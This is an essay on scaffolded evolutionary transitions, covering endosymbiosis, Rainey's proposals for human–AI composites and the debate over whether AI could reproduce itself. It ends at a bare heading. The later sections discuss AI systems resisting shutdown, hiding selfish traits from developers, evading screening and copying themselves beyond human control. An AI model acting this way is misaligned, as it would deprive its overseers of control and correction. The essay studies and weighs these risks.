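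The concept of internalization also does not fit endosymbiosis well. When a host protein takes over the division of a bacterium, the function moves from one partner to the other, so the pair has internalized nothing from outside. If we treat the bacteria as the collective and the host as their scaffold, they fail the test for internalization, because a chromatophore apparently dies without its amoeba. The bacteria have become more dependent on their scaffold over time. The theory therefore describes the start of an endosymbiosis better than its result.

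Something outside both partners could still have held them together before they replicated jointly. Bourrat and colleagues point out that neither partner in a lichen can live alone where lichens grow, so the two cannot separate there. The paper *Cymbomonas tetramitiformis* describes a "luggage" hypothesis for *Paulinella*. Some marine relatives eat cyanobacteria, while two photosynthetic strains live in fresh or brackish water. An ancestor that moved to a habitat with different prey might have done better by keeping its cyanobacteria than by digesting them. A photosynthetic species since found on marine sand flats in Korea is an exception to this pattern.

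Even if this account is right, the change in prey would have been only part of a scaffold. It would have made the partnership useful, much as predators made groups useful to the algae in the 50-week experiment, but it would not have divided the pairs or passed cyanobacteria on to the amoeba's offspring.

### How mitochondria may have begun

Biologists disagree about whether the partnership behind mitochondria began with mutual benefit, parasitism or the farming of prey. These accounts differ in how large a role outside structure could have played.

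If the partnership began with two free-living microbes exchanging useful chemicals, they had to stay close together for many generations before one lived inside the other. A surface or small pore could have kept the same lineages side by side, so outside structure might well have come first. If the bacterium was a parasite, the host's cells were already separate patches, and the parasite needed no other structure to live in groups. If the host captured bacteria and stored some as food, the host itself kept them in place.

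The *Ralstonia* experiment makes the parasitic route more plausible, since a harmful bacterium became less harmful over many rounds of inheritance. But a machine enforced that inheritance by discarding every spore without bacteria. In nature, something else would have had to offset the early harm, such as a benefit to the host or continual reinfection. The experiment also can't show what happened more than a billion years ago. The origin of mitochondria is weak evidence for scaffolding, because outside structure plays a large role in only one of these accounts.

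### The partnerships that failed

Organelles come only from partnerships that lasted, so they are a poor guide to how often new ones do. *Evolutionary dynamics of the chromatophore genome in three photosynthetic Paulinella species* calls the origin of plastids directly from cyanobacteria "exceedingly rare", with *Paulinella* the only known case besides the ancestor of plants and most familiar algae. Giger and colleagues think that bacteria often end up inside new hosts but that most of these encounters are short-lived. The success rate is unknown because nobody has counted the encounters.

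The definition of an organelle also biases the evidence. Coale and colleagues classified UCYN-A as an organelle partly because it imports host proteins and divides in step with its host. If biologists use the word only for partners that have lost some independence, organelles will always appear to confirm that inner partners lose independence. Partnerships like the natural one in *Rhizopus* go into a different category, and those that ended leave little trace.

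Implantation experiments can record failures as well as successes. When Giger and colleagues injected *Escherichia coli* into the fungus, the bacteria multiplied quickly and formed dense clumps. The fungus sealed them off by building walls across its filaments and kept growing elsewhere. The experimenters found no *E. coli* in the spores, using a method that could detect one colonized spore in a million. Earlier attempts to install *E. coli* or cyanobacteria in yeast had also failed to produce stable partnerships, even under strict selection. To estimate the odds of a stable partnership more fairly, experimenters could implant many kinds of bacteria into many hosts, chosen regardless of apparent compatibility, and count how many pairs persist after the sorting stops.

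## The argument that humans and AI could become one reproducing unit

In an endosymbiosis, both partners could reproduce before they met. AI devices can't reproduce, but people can easily copy what is on them. In his 2023 paper, Rainey argues that a rule about this copying could turn a person and an AI device into a single unit of selection. Such a pair is one kind of human–AI composite. Another is an organization together with its AI systems.

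Rainey first considers whether groups of people, without AI, could become units like beehives. A government could assign everyone to a group, allow people to have children only within it, and let successful groups split in two and replace the others. Selection would then act on groups for as long as the government enforced the rules. But Rainey sees almost no chance that the groups would keep up the arrangement without enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking rules that disadvantaged them. He thinks a partnership with AI would be far easier to start and sustain.

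### A rule about devices

His argument has five steps:

1. People differ from one another, have children, and resemble their parents.
2. AI affects people's health, choice of partner and much else, and so how many children they have.
3. A law or custom gives every child an AI device and requires parents to copy onto it the algorithms that their own use has shaped.
4. Pairs of person and device now vary, reproduce and resemble their parent pairs, so natural selection acts on the pairs.
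5. Selection makes the partners more dependent on each other, until they no longer need the rule.

The third step is the scaffold, because the law or custom makes the devices reproduce and resemble their parent devices. The pairs in the fourth step are only Darwinian-like, because they would stop passing on the partnership if the law or custom lapsed. Reproduction is internalized only in the fifth step.

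Rainey notes that some of this already happens without a rule. Parents hand down phones with their apps and information, and children with new phones often share their parents' subscriptions. He also suggests that children should inherit algorithms from only one parent, as usually happens with mitochondria. He argues that if both parents passed on mitochondria, conflict between the two sets could harm the offspring.

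The fifth step is the weakest. Selection might well make people more dependent on AI, but someone who can't manage without AI doesn't need their parents' AI in particular, because they could buy a new device. People with poor eyesight depend on glasses, but their children don't usually wear the same pair. To internalize heredity, the people or the devices would have to ensure that the parents' algorithms reached the children even when no rule required it.

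Rainey supports this step with the experiment on red and green bacteria and the related model of communities. But both types of cell could already reproduce, and in the experiment their heredity still came from the scaffold. He also suggests that future AI devices might largely determine how they pass on information. That would fill the gap, but AI systems would then direct part of their own reproduction, which is much more than the copying rule requires.

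One objection is that the argument would also apply to hammers, which affect people's fitness and are passed down through cultures. Rainey replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, while AI can learn from a person and prompt an immediate reaction, so people and AI can adapt to each other quickly. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect people more than hammers do, but it doesn't explain how the AI in different families would stay different for generations.

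### One system spread through society

In September 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion piece in *PNAS* about a less personal kind of AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a passage describing a hypothetical global system, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Competition and economic pressure would embed it in institutions, where it would learn from people and shape what they do. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* summarizes one possible outcome, in which humans become parts of a larger entity that AI coordinates.

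*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg point to. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI systems, which then affect how people behave, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In the future Rainey and Hochberg describe, humans would supply reproduction and energy, while AI would handle information.

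These signs show that AI influences people, but not that any human–AI composite reproduces. If a single system included everyone, there would also be no variation among systems for selection to act on. Bownds reads the piece as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of cultures and AI, which would supply some variation. But Rainey's 2023 paper gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, and says that societies do not leave offspring societies the way beehives leave offspring hives.

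### Three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates the possibilities that the earlier papers had raised.

| | Does the AI reproduce? | How would composites reproduce? | Nearest existing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: persistent AI | No | They would not, except in a borderline case | Large language models |
| Route 2: AI lineages | Yes, independently | Humans and AI lineages would come to reproduce together | Self-copying programs in research on digital evolution |
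| Route 3: inherited AI | Only as part of human inheritance | Children would receive AI derived from their parents' AI | Phones and accounts that parents pass on |

Rainey places current language models on the first route because they persist and change without reproducing independently. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate from one version to the next. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on changes they acquired during their lives. *Cognition spaces* (2026) uses the same comparison to describe how people and AI now adapt to each other. It suggests that the process could become Darwinian if AI gained real agency and evolved on its own.

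In the first route, AI can change which people do well, but the human-AI composite has no offspring. Rainey allows one borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system. People would still do all the reproducing, but their success would depend on the system.

The second route resembles endosymbiosis more closely, because both partners would have their own lineages. Their interests could conflict, so they would need something like the policing mechanisms that organisms have. The third route generalizes the 2023 argument. In his October 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey calls his original device example "naive" and explains that reliable transmission from parent to offspring matters more than the device.

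The draft's discussion of language raises a problem for this argument. Every child acquires a language, and Rainey says that human thought and society are unthinkable without one. But he denies that language has made humans a new kind of individual, because it has no evolutionary interests separate from theirs. He also says that reliable transmission is enough to produce heritable differences in the fitness of composites. Most children learn their parents' language, so by this standard people and their languages should already be composites. If a composite also needs a partner with separate interests, then a device whose contents parents copy doesn't qualify either.

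The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that the 2026 paper sets out conditions for recognizing a transition but does not predict one. This is more cautious than Rainey's 2023 claim that such transitions were "imminently realizable".

### A lineage from within

Rainey calls a transition autogenic when one of the parts originates inside the lineage it later joins. Mitochondria came from outside the host's lineage, but humans made AI, so he used transmissible cancers as his example of a new lineage arising from within an existing one.

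Most cancers die with the animal they arise in, but in a transmissible cancer, living tumour cells pass to other animals and keep dividing. One spreads among dogs, another causes facial tumours in Tasmanian devils, and several have evolved independently in marine bivalves. Each began as a body cell that escaped the controls on its growth. That cell's descendants now accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection as a population separate from their hosts.

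Transmissible cancers show that part of an organism can found an independent lineage, but they remain harmful to their hosts and have not joined them in a larger unit. Rainey argues that such a lineage could instead become integrated, and cites the bacterial mats, in which smooth cells that destroy the mat can also serve as its propagules. The mats are a fair example of integration, but smooth and wrinkly cells are close relatives, unlike humans and AI.

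A more important difference is that a cancer cell inherits its complete ability to divide from the animal it came from, while AI inherits nothing comparable from humans. Cancers therefore show how a lineage that can already reproduce may escape control, but not how something people make could begin to reproduce.

In the 2025 draft, Rainey gives another biological precedent, the peroxisome, a small compartment in cells that helps with metabolism. Peroxisomes assemble from proteins encoded in the cell's nucleus, have no DNA, and pass reliably to daughter cells. In the third route, AI would likewise originate within its maker and be passed on with it. But Rainey concedes that parts like peroxisomes have no separate evolutionary interests, so they have not created a new individual.

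### Human generations and model generations

Even if parents followed the copying rule, selection on the pairs would be slow. Suppose that children receive their mother's AI unchanged, and that women with one kind of AI have 2% more children than women with another. If a tenth of women start with the first kind, it will take about 111 generations to reach half of them, or more than 3,000 years at 30 years per generation. An advantage of 10% would shorten this to about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years.

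Rainey expects selection to produce dependence "rapidly", but he doesn't discuss generation time in either paper. People may well come to depend on AI within a few years, through habit or because employers and schools require it. That would not be evidence of selection on human-AI pairs, since it could happen without some people having more children than others.

Companies replace AI models within months, and the replacements come from outside the family. That outside source is the problem, rather than AI changing faster than people do. Mitochondria also divide many times in each human generation, but their copies stay within the family line. If a family's model were replaced every six months and each new version kept 90% of whatever made the family's AI distinctive, less than 0.2% of that distinctiveness would remain after 60 replacements, or 30 years. If each version kept 99%, a little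 over half would remain.

The third route could still work if families kept something that survived each change of model, such as a long record of their preferences and past decisions that a new model could read. But the inheritance would depend on companies continuing to support the record, and the record's effect might change with each new model.

For the argument to hold, inherited AI must also cause differences in how many children families have. Wealth might instead give some families both better AI and more children. Selection would then favour the pairs only in the sense that it favours a fast herd of deer when each deer survives by its own speed. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar families with different inherited AI and follow them for at least two generations.

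### When families share the same AI

Rainey says that humans and their microbes would evolve together as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and no others arrived later. He does not apply this strict condition to AI, which would seldom meet it because millions of families may use the same model, and an update reaches all of them at once. Developers can also learn from many users when they train the next version.

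Sharing weakens selection on pairs in two ways. It reduces the differences between families, and it lets a useful feature spread to everyone even if the family that first had it leaves no more descendants than others. In the bacterial mat experiments, pooling the propagules was enough to stop the lines from becoming significantly fitter.

Rainey admits that the information passed to children could probably never be free of outside influence. His main worry is that governments, or political or religious groups, could insert algorithms that serve their own ends. This worry is reasonable, but putting the same algorithms on every device would also make the pairs more alike, which would weaken the selection his argument depends on.

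A government could instead keep each family's AI separate by banning outside updates. Their AI would then fall behind what others could buy, so parents would have a strong reason to break the rule. Rainey gives much the same reason for thinking that enforced human groups would never become self-sustaining.

Published responses have mostly put Rainey's idea in context or extended it, without testing these points. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduced the Royal Society theme issue that contained his paper. They chose to close the issue with an article by Daniel McShea, who gives four reasons to believe that a human transition has not happened, is not under way and is unlikely soon. Rainey cites McShea and agrees with him about beehive-like human societies, but makes an exception for partnerships with AI. In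 *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) accepts the evolutionary framework and asks what more a composite would need in order to think as one individual.

### Firms that found firms

Rainey's 2026 paper also applies the idea to businesses, which avoids some of these difficulties. Firms already differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. He suggests that a firm could store its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system. People could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff there, founding a new firm that resembled the old one. Competition would then favour the firms that most reliably produced successful descendants.

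Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt, of the University of Vienna, with ideas behind this suggestion. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that most organizations don't regularly replicate now because training people and transferring a structure is expensive. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, could lower this cost because people can copy them along with what they have learned. His results come from theoretical analysis, not from observing firms, and he describes them as preliminary.

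Firms could found new firms within years or even months, so human generation time would matter much less. The argument also wouldn't depend on AI affecting how many children people have. Firms can also keep their routines private, which would preserve more of the differences between them, though many firms might still buy the same underlying model.

However, the human part of a firm would not reproduce along with the AI part. A descendant firm would inherit mainly the AI system and its stored routines. It would hire its staff from the general population, and they could leave for a competitor. Firms would still need people, but more as a resource to obtain than as a partner whose reproduction is tied to their own. If this is a transition at all, it is quite different from one in which two lineages come to reproduce together.

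Franchises already have some of the features that Rainey describes. A restaurant chain can open a branch by copying its manuals, training and equipment and hiring local staff, and the new branch will closely resemble the others. But head office usually decides where to open branches and which ones to close, much as the experimenters decided which lines of bacteria to continue. AI could make the copying cheaper without removing head office. To test whether firms had internalized their reproduction, we would have to check whether descendant firms kept founding others without a head office or investors arranging it.

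### Which partner ends up in control

Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition does not necessarily control the resulting individual. Once selection acts on the composite, it favors composites that reproduce well, regardless of which part made the other. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction and the flow of information may take control. Humans could then become like mitochondria, necessary but subordinate.

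He supports this with evidence that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition, and that the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell ended up with unequal control. This shows that a partner can become subordinate, but not that the subordinate partner was the one that started the transition, since biologists disagree about how the partnership began. It is also unclear which partner humans resemble. In the third route, people are more like the host, which kept most of the control, because they can reproduce without AI while their devices depend on people to copy them.

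The warning is more convincing for firms. Rainey expects firms of this kind to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with AI-mediated routines. Nobody would have to intend this. If firms with compliant staff were easier to copy, they would become more common, and fewer jobs would let people override the system. Owners and governments could still require human control, but firms that did so might face competition from firms that did not.

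Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary that a human–AI transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organization. But a stable whole doesn't guarantee that its parts do well. A human body is far more complex than a free-living cell, yet most of its cells leave no descendants after it dies.

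## The argument about AI systems that would reproduce on their own

One of Rainey's routes to a human–AI composite starts with AI lineages that already reproduce independently of people, which current language models don't do. A model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. People, or programs they have set up, copy the file, find a computer to run it on and pay for the electricity.

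The theory applies only partly to AI systems. In the patch models, every cell can divide from the start, and the scaffold adds only the reproduction of groups, whereas with AI, people supply the copying itself. The models show how things that already reproduce can come to reproduce as groups, but not how something that can't reproduce could start. An AI system beginning to copy itself would be an evolutionary transition in individuality only if entities that used to reproduce separately had joined to form it.

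The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human intervention. Viruses suggest that this requirement is too strict, at least as a condition for evolving. Black and colleagues cite them as a case of scaffolded reproduction, because a virus can reproduce only with the machinery of a host cell. Viruses nevertheless evolve quickly, and many are very good at getting cells to copy them. They still need cells after a long history of selection, so selection under a scaffold doesn't have to end in internalization. AI systems might likewise evolve in ways that lead people to copy them more, without ever becoming able to copy themselves.

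### Replication in porous rock

Black and colleagues also touch on the origin of life, which is closer to the case of AI. The first chemistry couldn't replicate, so natural selection can't explain how it began to. They suggest that its surroundings, perhaps alkaline thermal vents, might have supplied what it lacked. At these vents, heated water that has flowed over the mineral serpentine comes out rich in hydrogen and meets acidic seawater in a maze of small compartments. Carbon dioxide might react there to form biologically active compounds.

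Black and colleagues say that the build-up of these compounds in the pores could start a replicative process. They mention templated production, in which one molecule guides the making of another, but they don't work out the steps. Perhaps compounds from a full pore leaked into an empty one and started the same reactions there. If pores differed in their chemistry and some seeded more new pores than others, selection could have acted on pores before any molecule could copy itself.

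This has the right form for a comparison with AI, but Black and colleagues offer it as an idea for future experiments, without a model or data. Their simulations don't support it, because the cells in them already divide. Doulcier and colleagues say their model could apply to molecules held in mineral deposits, but its particles can duplicate too.

The comparison is also inexact because early chemistry had to acquire heredity, whereas computers already copy files almost perfectly. An AI system would instead need to start the copying, obtain a computer for the copy and keep the copy running.

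### The three conditions in AI terms

The conditions for internalization that Doulcier and colleagues derived are useful as questions, even though they come from a model of particles that can reproduce. To apply them, we first have to decide what the scaffold is. If we defined the scaffold as all copying by people, removing it would end that copying, and the first condition would fail by definition. Doulcier and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping the patches and changing only their size.

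A workable equivalent is for people to let AI systems handle part of their own copying. For example, a system might decide when to start more copies of itself, or help choose and train its successor. Removing the scaffold would mean withdrawing that permission, though people could still copy models as before.

The first condition then requires both kinds of copying to be stable without the permission. Copying by people is stable if a model gains nothing from small steps towards copying itself. This seems likely, because a system that can copy its weights but can't find a computer to run them on leaves no working descendants and may alarm its owner. If developers and users drop such variants when they notice them, that would be evidence for this.

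Self-directed copying is stable only if each running copy makes, on average, at least one more before someone shuts it down. Suppose a system starts a new copy every 20 days and defenders find each copy after 10 days on average. Each copy then makes an average of half a new copy, and the population dies out. If defenders take 40 days, each copy makes two on average, and the population grows. Researchers could measure this average on a closed network where nobody helps the copies and a team tries to remove them. They would have to follow many generations, since early success might depend on a few poorly protected machines. They should also check that variants that put less effort into copying themselves don't take over.

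A population that passed this test would still rely on people to make chips and generate power. This reliance need not disqualify it if Bourrat is right that complete independence from the environment is too strict a standard.

The second condition is that, while the permission lasts, variants with more control over their own copying leave more copies because of that control. If people copy a model thousands of times only because it writes good code, it doesn't meet this condition, since its control over copying has contributed nothing. To test the condition, researchers could compare variants that are equally useful and equally cheap but differ in how much they influence their own copying, and count their descendants over several generations. Public records of how people copy and alter models can show which lineages grow, but they seldom show why.

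The third condition is that the change must go far enough before people withdraw the permission. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the permission at several stages in a closed trial and seeing when self-directed copying continues, much as Giger and colleagues stopped sorting spores to see whether the fungus kept its bacteria. Measurements of what AI systems can do alone give some idea of how close they are, but maintaining a population requires much more than making one copy.

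### Does competition favour self-serving AI?

The second condition is the most disputed, because it depends on what selection favours. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that promote their own spread. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He bases the first claim on conditions like Lewontin's, namely that AI systems vary, new ones keep features of old ones, and some spread more than others.

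*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies the word "selfish" to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The word doesn't imply a motive here. An AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret, because people then have less control over how those AIs work inside.

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with an invented scenario. Companies hand more and more work to AI because it is cheaper than human labour, and companies that hold back lose to their rivals. After months or years without needing to correct the AI, they stop checking its work and give it access to bank accounts and control over other AIs. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it usually performs better and other companies adopt it. Some AIs persuade people not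 to switch them off. Eventually AIs run the development of new AIs, and people lose influence over what the new AIs are like.

Most of this gives companies a reason to adopt ruthless AIs, but not AIs that copy themselves. A company that profits from a law-breaking AI can make more copies of it itself. Resistance to being switched off matters for the first condition, since a copy that runs for longer has more time to make others. But control over reproduction comes in mainly at the last step, and companies might take that step to save time and money even if no earlier AI had evolved to seek that control.

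Hendrycks also expects evolution to be fast, because several AI generations might pass within a few minutes. That is plausible for small programs that rewrite their own code, but training a new large model takes weeks or months.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that the selection of AI systems so far resembles dog breeding. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses.

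Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself. If developers weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful, selfishness reduces a system's chances of having successors.

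They add that AI development differs from typical natural selection in other ways. Developers borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and they often redesign systems in large steps. It is unclear whether variation would come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes.

AI could become more dangerous without gaining any control over its own copying. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, but Hendrycks tends to treat the question of whether AI becomes more dangerous and the question of whether it controls its own copying as one.

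An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a system would have to be selfish already, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For evolution to explain it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but as Boudry and Friederich admit, deception that arose some other way could be just as catastrophic.

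Boudry and Friederich make the stronger argument about present selection. But they define domestication by who controls reproduction, and humans could lose that control, so AI's current domestication doesn't show that it will stay domesticated. They recognize this, and say that AI systems that began copying themselves without supervision would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. They agree that this could be very dangerous, but doubt that selection among such systems would always be blind, because a capable AI might plan its own successors.

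### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026, Eörs Szathmáry, who wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith, joined the dispute by publishing a paper in *PNAS* with the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper is about evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The part of the abstract reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment.

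One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. They say that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" (quoted in The NESS, a blog, 2026). Tierra is good evidence of what can happen once programs copy themselves, but it doesn't show how they might begin to, because its creator, Thomas Ray, wrote the first self-copying program by hand.

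They think some methods of AI development are becoming more like an ecosystem, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests, and that the test results largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but coding is also the skill that agents need to build better successors. Selecting agents for coding may also select for the ability to produce the next generation, though not for any tendency to do so unasked.

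Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with animals gives false reassurance. Breeders select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which could erode human control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a poor test because they only choose moves in a game. An AI agent with access to computers and money could use greater ability in many more ways. Boudry's broader point, that ability doesn't by itself create a wish to escape control, still holds.

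They also object that nobody controls the copying of models whose weights anyone can download. Thousands of users can modify such a model, and they may favour versions that evade filters or hold people's attention. Boudry answers that these users are still breeders, however many there are, and that their varied aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction. He is probably right about the general direction, but a self-copying lineage would need to start only once. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing one, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did so within a year.

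Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the risk of both the model and the whole system around it. This seems sensible, because a model that can't reproduce in a chat window might be able to as part of an agent with its own cloud account.

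### When people watch the scaffold

People who copy AI systems, unlike the scaffolds in the models, can see some of what is happening and respond. They can retrain an AI system, refuse to copy it or withdraw its permissions, perhaps before self-directed copying has developed far enough to survive. Boudry says AI companies already respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against such behavior in later releases.

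But people have to detect a problem before they can respond to it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system tries to copy itself, on average, once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no attempts. If the system then handles a million tasks for customers, it will try about a hundred times.

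Imperfect control can also favour whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Imagine that 1% of self-copying variants are evasive. In each round, a screen removes 99% of the ordinary variants but only 90% of the evasive ones, and the survivors multiply back to the original number. Evasive variants then make up about 9% of the population after one round, 50% after two, and 91% after three.

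Boudry accepts that this could happen among feral AIs. It could also happen among domesticated ones, but only if the variants that pass the tests contribute to the next generation. Developers would interrupt the process if they started again from an older version when they found a problem, but might not if they trained each new model on the outputs of whichever one passed.

People can also respond by loosening control. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies stop checking because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Relaxing the scaffold in this way could make internalization easier, because systems would gain independence in steps that each looked safe.

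The people involved also don't act together. A company that sees a warning sign may worry that its rivals will carry on, and it can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". Such control would address the problem of many breeders, but it seems unachievable for models that are already public.

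### Building self-copying directly

Gradual selection may not be needed. Rainey notes that scaffolding theory could guide the top-down engineering of transitions. An AI designer could skip the scaffold and give an agent the tools and instructions to copy itself. The second condition would no longer matter, and the designer could take the system across any valley that small changes could not cross. Part of the first condition would still apply, because the copies would have to replace themselves faster than people removed them.

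Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves in some tests. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, too, thinks someone will probably release self-copying AI at some point, by accident or out of malice.

Self-copying could also arise without selection or deliberate design. An AI system pursuing some other goal might copy itself because it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay published in Quillette, replies that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

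A system that copies itself does not necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of variation. Similarly, an AI that made only exact copies of itself could spread but would not adapt. If it could also rewrite its instructions or retrain its weights, it could pass on improvements it had made to itself instead of waiting for random mutations.

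Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That record is only partly reassuring, because most viruses don't improve themselves. But a large AI model needs much more computing power than a virus, which should make its copies easier to find. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, people should act before they know which consideration matters more.

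An AI designed to copy itself might still need a scaffold to last. The fungus that Giger and colleagues injected with bacteria soon lost them without the sorting machine. A self-copying AI whose copies each left half a successor on average would also soon disappear on its own. If people kept restarting it, for research, profit or mischief, the variants that ran longer or copied themselves more successfully could become more common, until the restarts were no longer necessary.

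## How AI models are copied, varied and inherited today

If a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can download a copy of this open-weight model and alter it. If the developer keeps the weights private, customers can send the model requests and receive its answers, but they can't copy it.

### From release to derivative models

Staff at the Chinese company Alibaba trained the open-weight language model Qwen2.5-7B and uploaded its weights to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. The platform shows which account makes each upload. For example, Qwen's page lists the account that published a newer Qwen4 model.

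A person or an automated program requests a model's files, and Hugging Face's servers send a copy. The platform's download figures count these requests. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that one user or program can generate several downloads, and that a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

People with a copy can then make a derivative model. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted four main types in Hugging Face's records up to February 2026:

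| Type | What people do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned model | Train the weights further on new data | 243,502 |
| Quantized model | Store the weights less precisely to save memory | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combine the weights of several models | 14,455 |

Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions, and a user called bartowski published a quantized version of that model. Nvidia combined the instruction-following version with an image model from Google to make Eagle2.5-8B. Wei and colleagues class this as a merge, although the two parents are built too differently for Nvidia to have averaged their weights.

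People other than a model's original developers do much of the copying and adapting. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Qwen's team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face's figures draw on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which compiled download histories for 851,000 models.

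Developers can also copy a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small Qwen model on text from R1, DeepSeek's much larger model. The new model got its starting weights from one parent, the Qwen model, and much of its style of reasoning from the other, R1. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace where models came from, includes nine models that developers trained from this distilled model.

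AI systems now carry out some of these steps. Hugging Face publishes data on coding agents, which search the platform for models, upload datasets and train models on its computers. These agents have made tens of millions of requests. But the data give only each agent's share of agent traffic, so the share of all copying done by agents is unknown. The data also don't show which requests a person asked for.

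### A closed model from training to retirement

With a closed model like GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, engineers start the training, software saves copies of the weights along the way, and the company chooses a version to release. Other software loads that version onto many servers, starting more copies when demand rises and shutting some down when it falls. Nobody has to approve each copy, but people wrote the rules that the software follows, and the model plays no part in applying them.

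OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name after its release. In April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the model had become too flattering. Customers could also have OpenAI fine-tune the model, though OpenAI kept the resulting weights.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after many of them complained. It removed the model again in February 2026. Retiring a model in this way means only that the company stops running it for customers. The weights can stay in storage, and Anthropic has promised to keep those of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retired model is more like a dormant spore than a dead cell, except that it can't become active until someone loads it.

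Outsiders can't tell which later models inherited anything from GPT-4o. A successor might start from GPT-4o's weights, train on its outputs, or share only its engineers and their methods. This uncertainty is one reason to take seriously Rainey's view that current models persist and change without really having descendants.

### Nearly two million models

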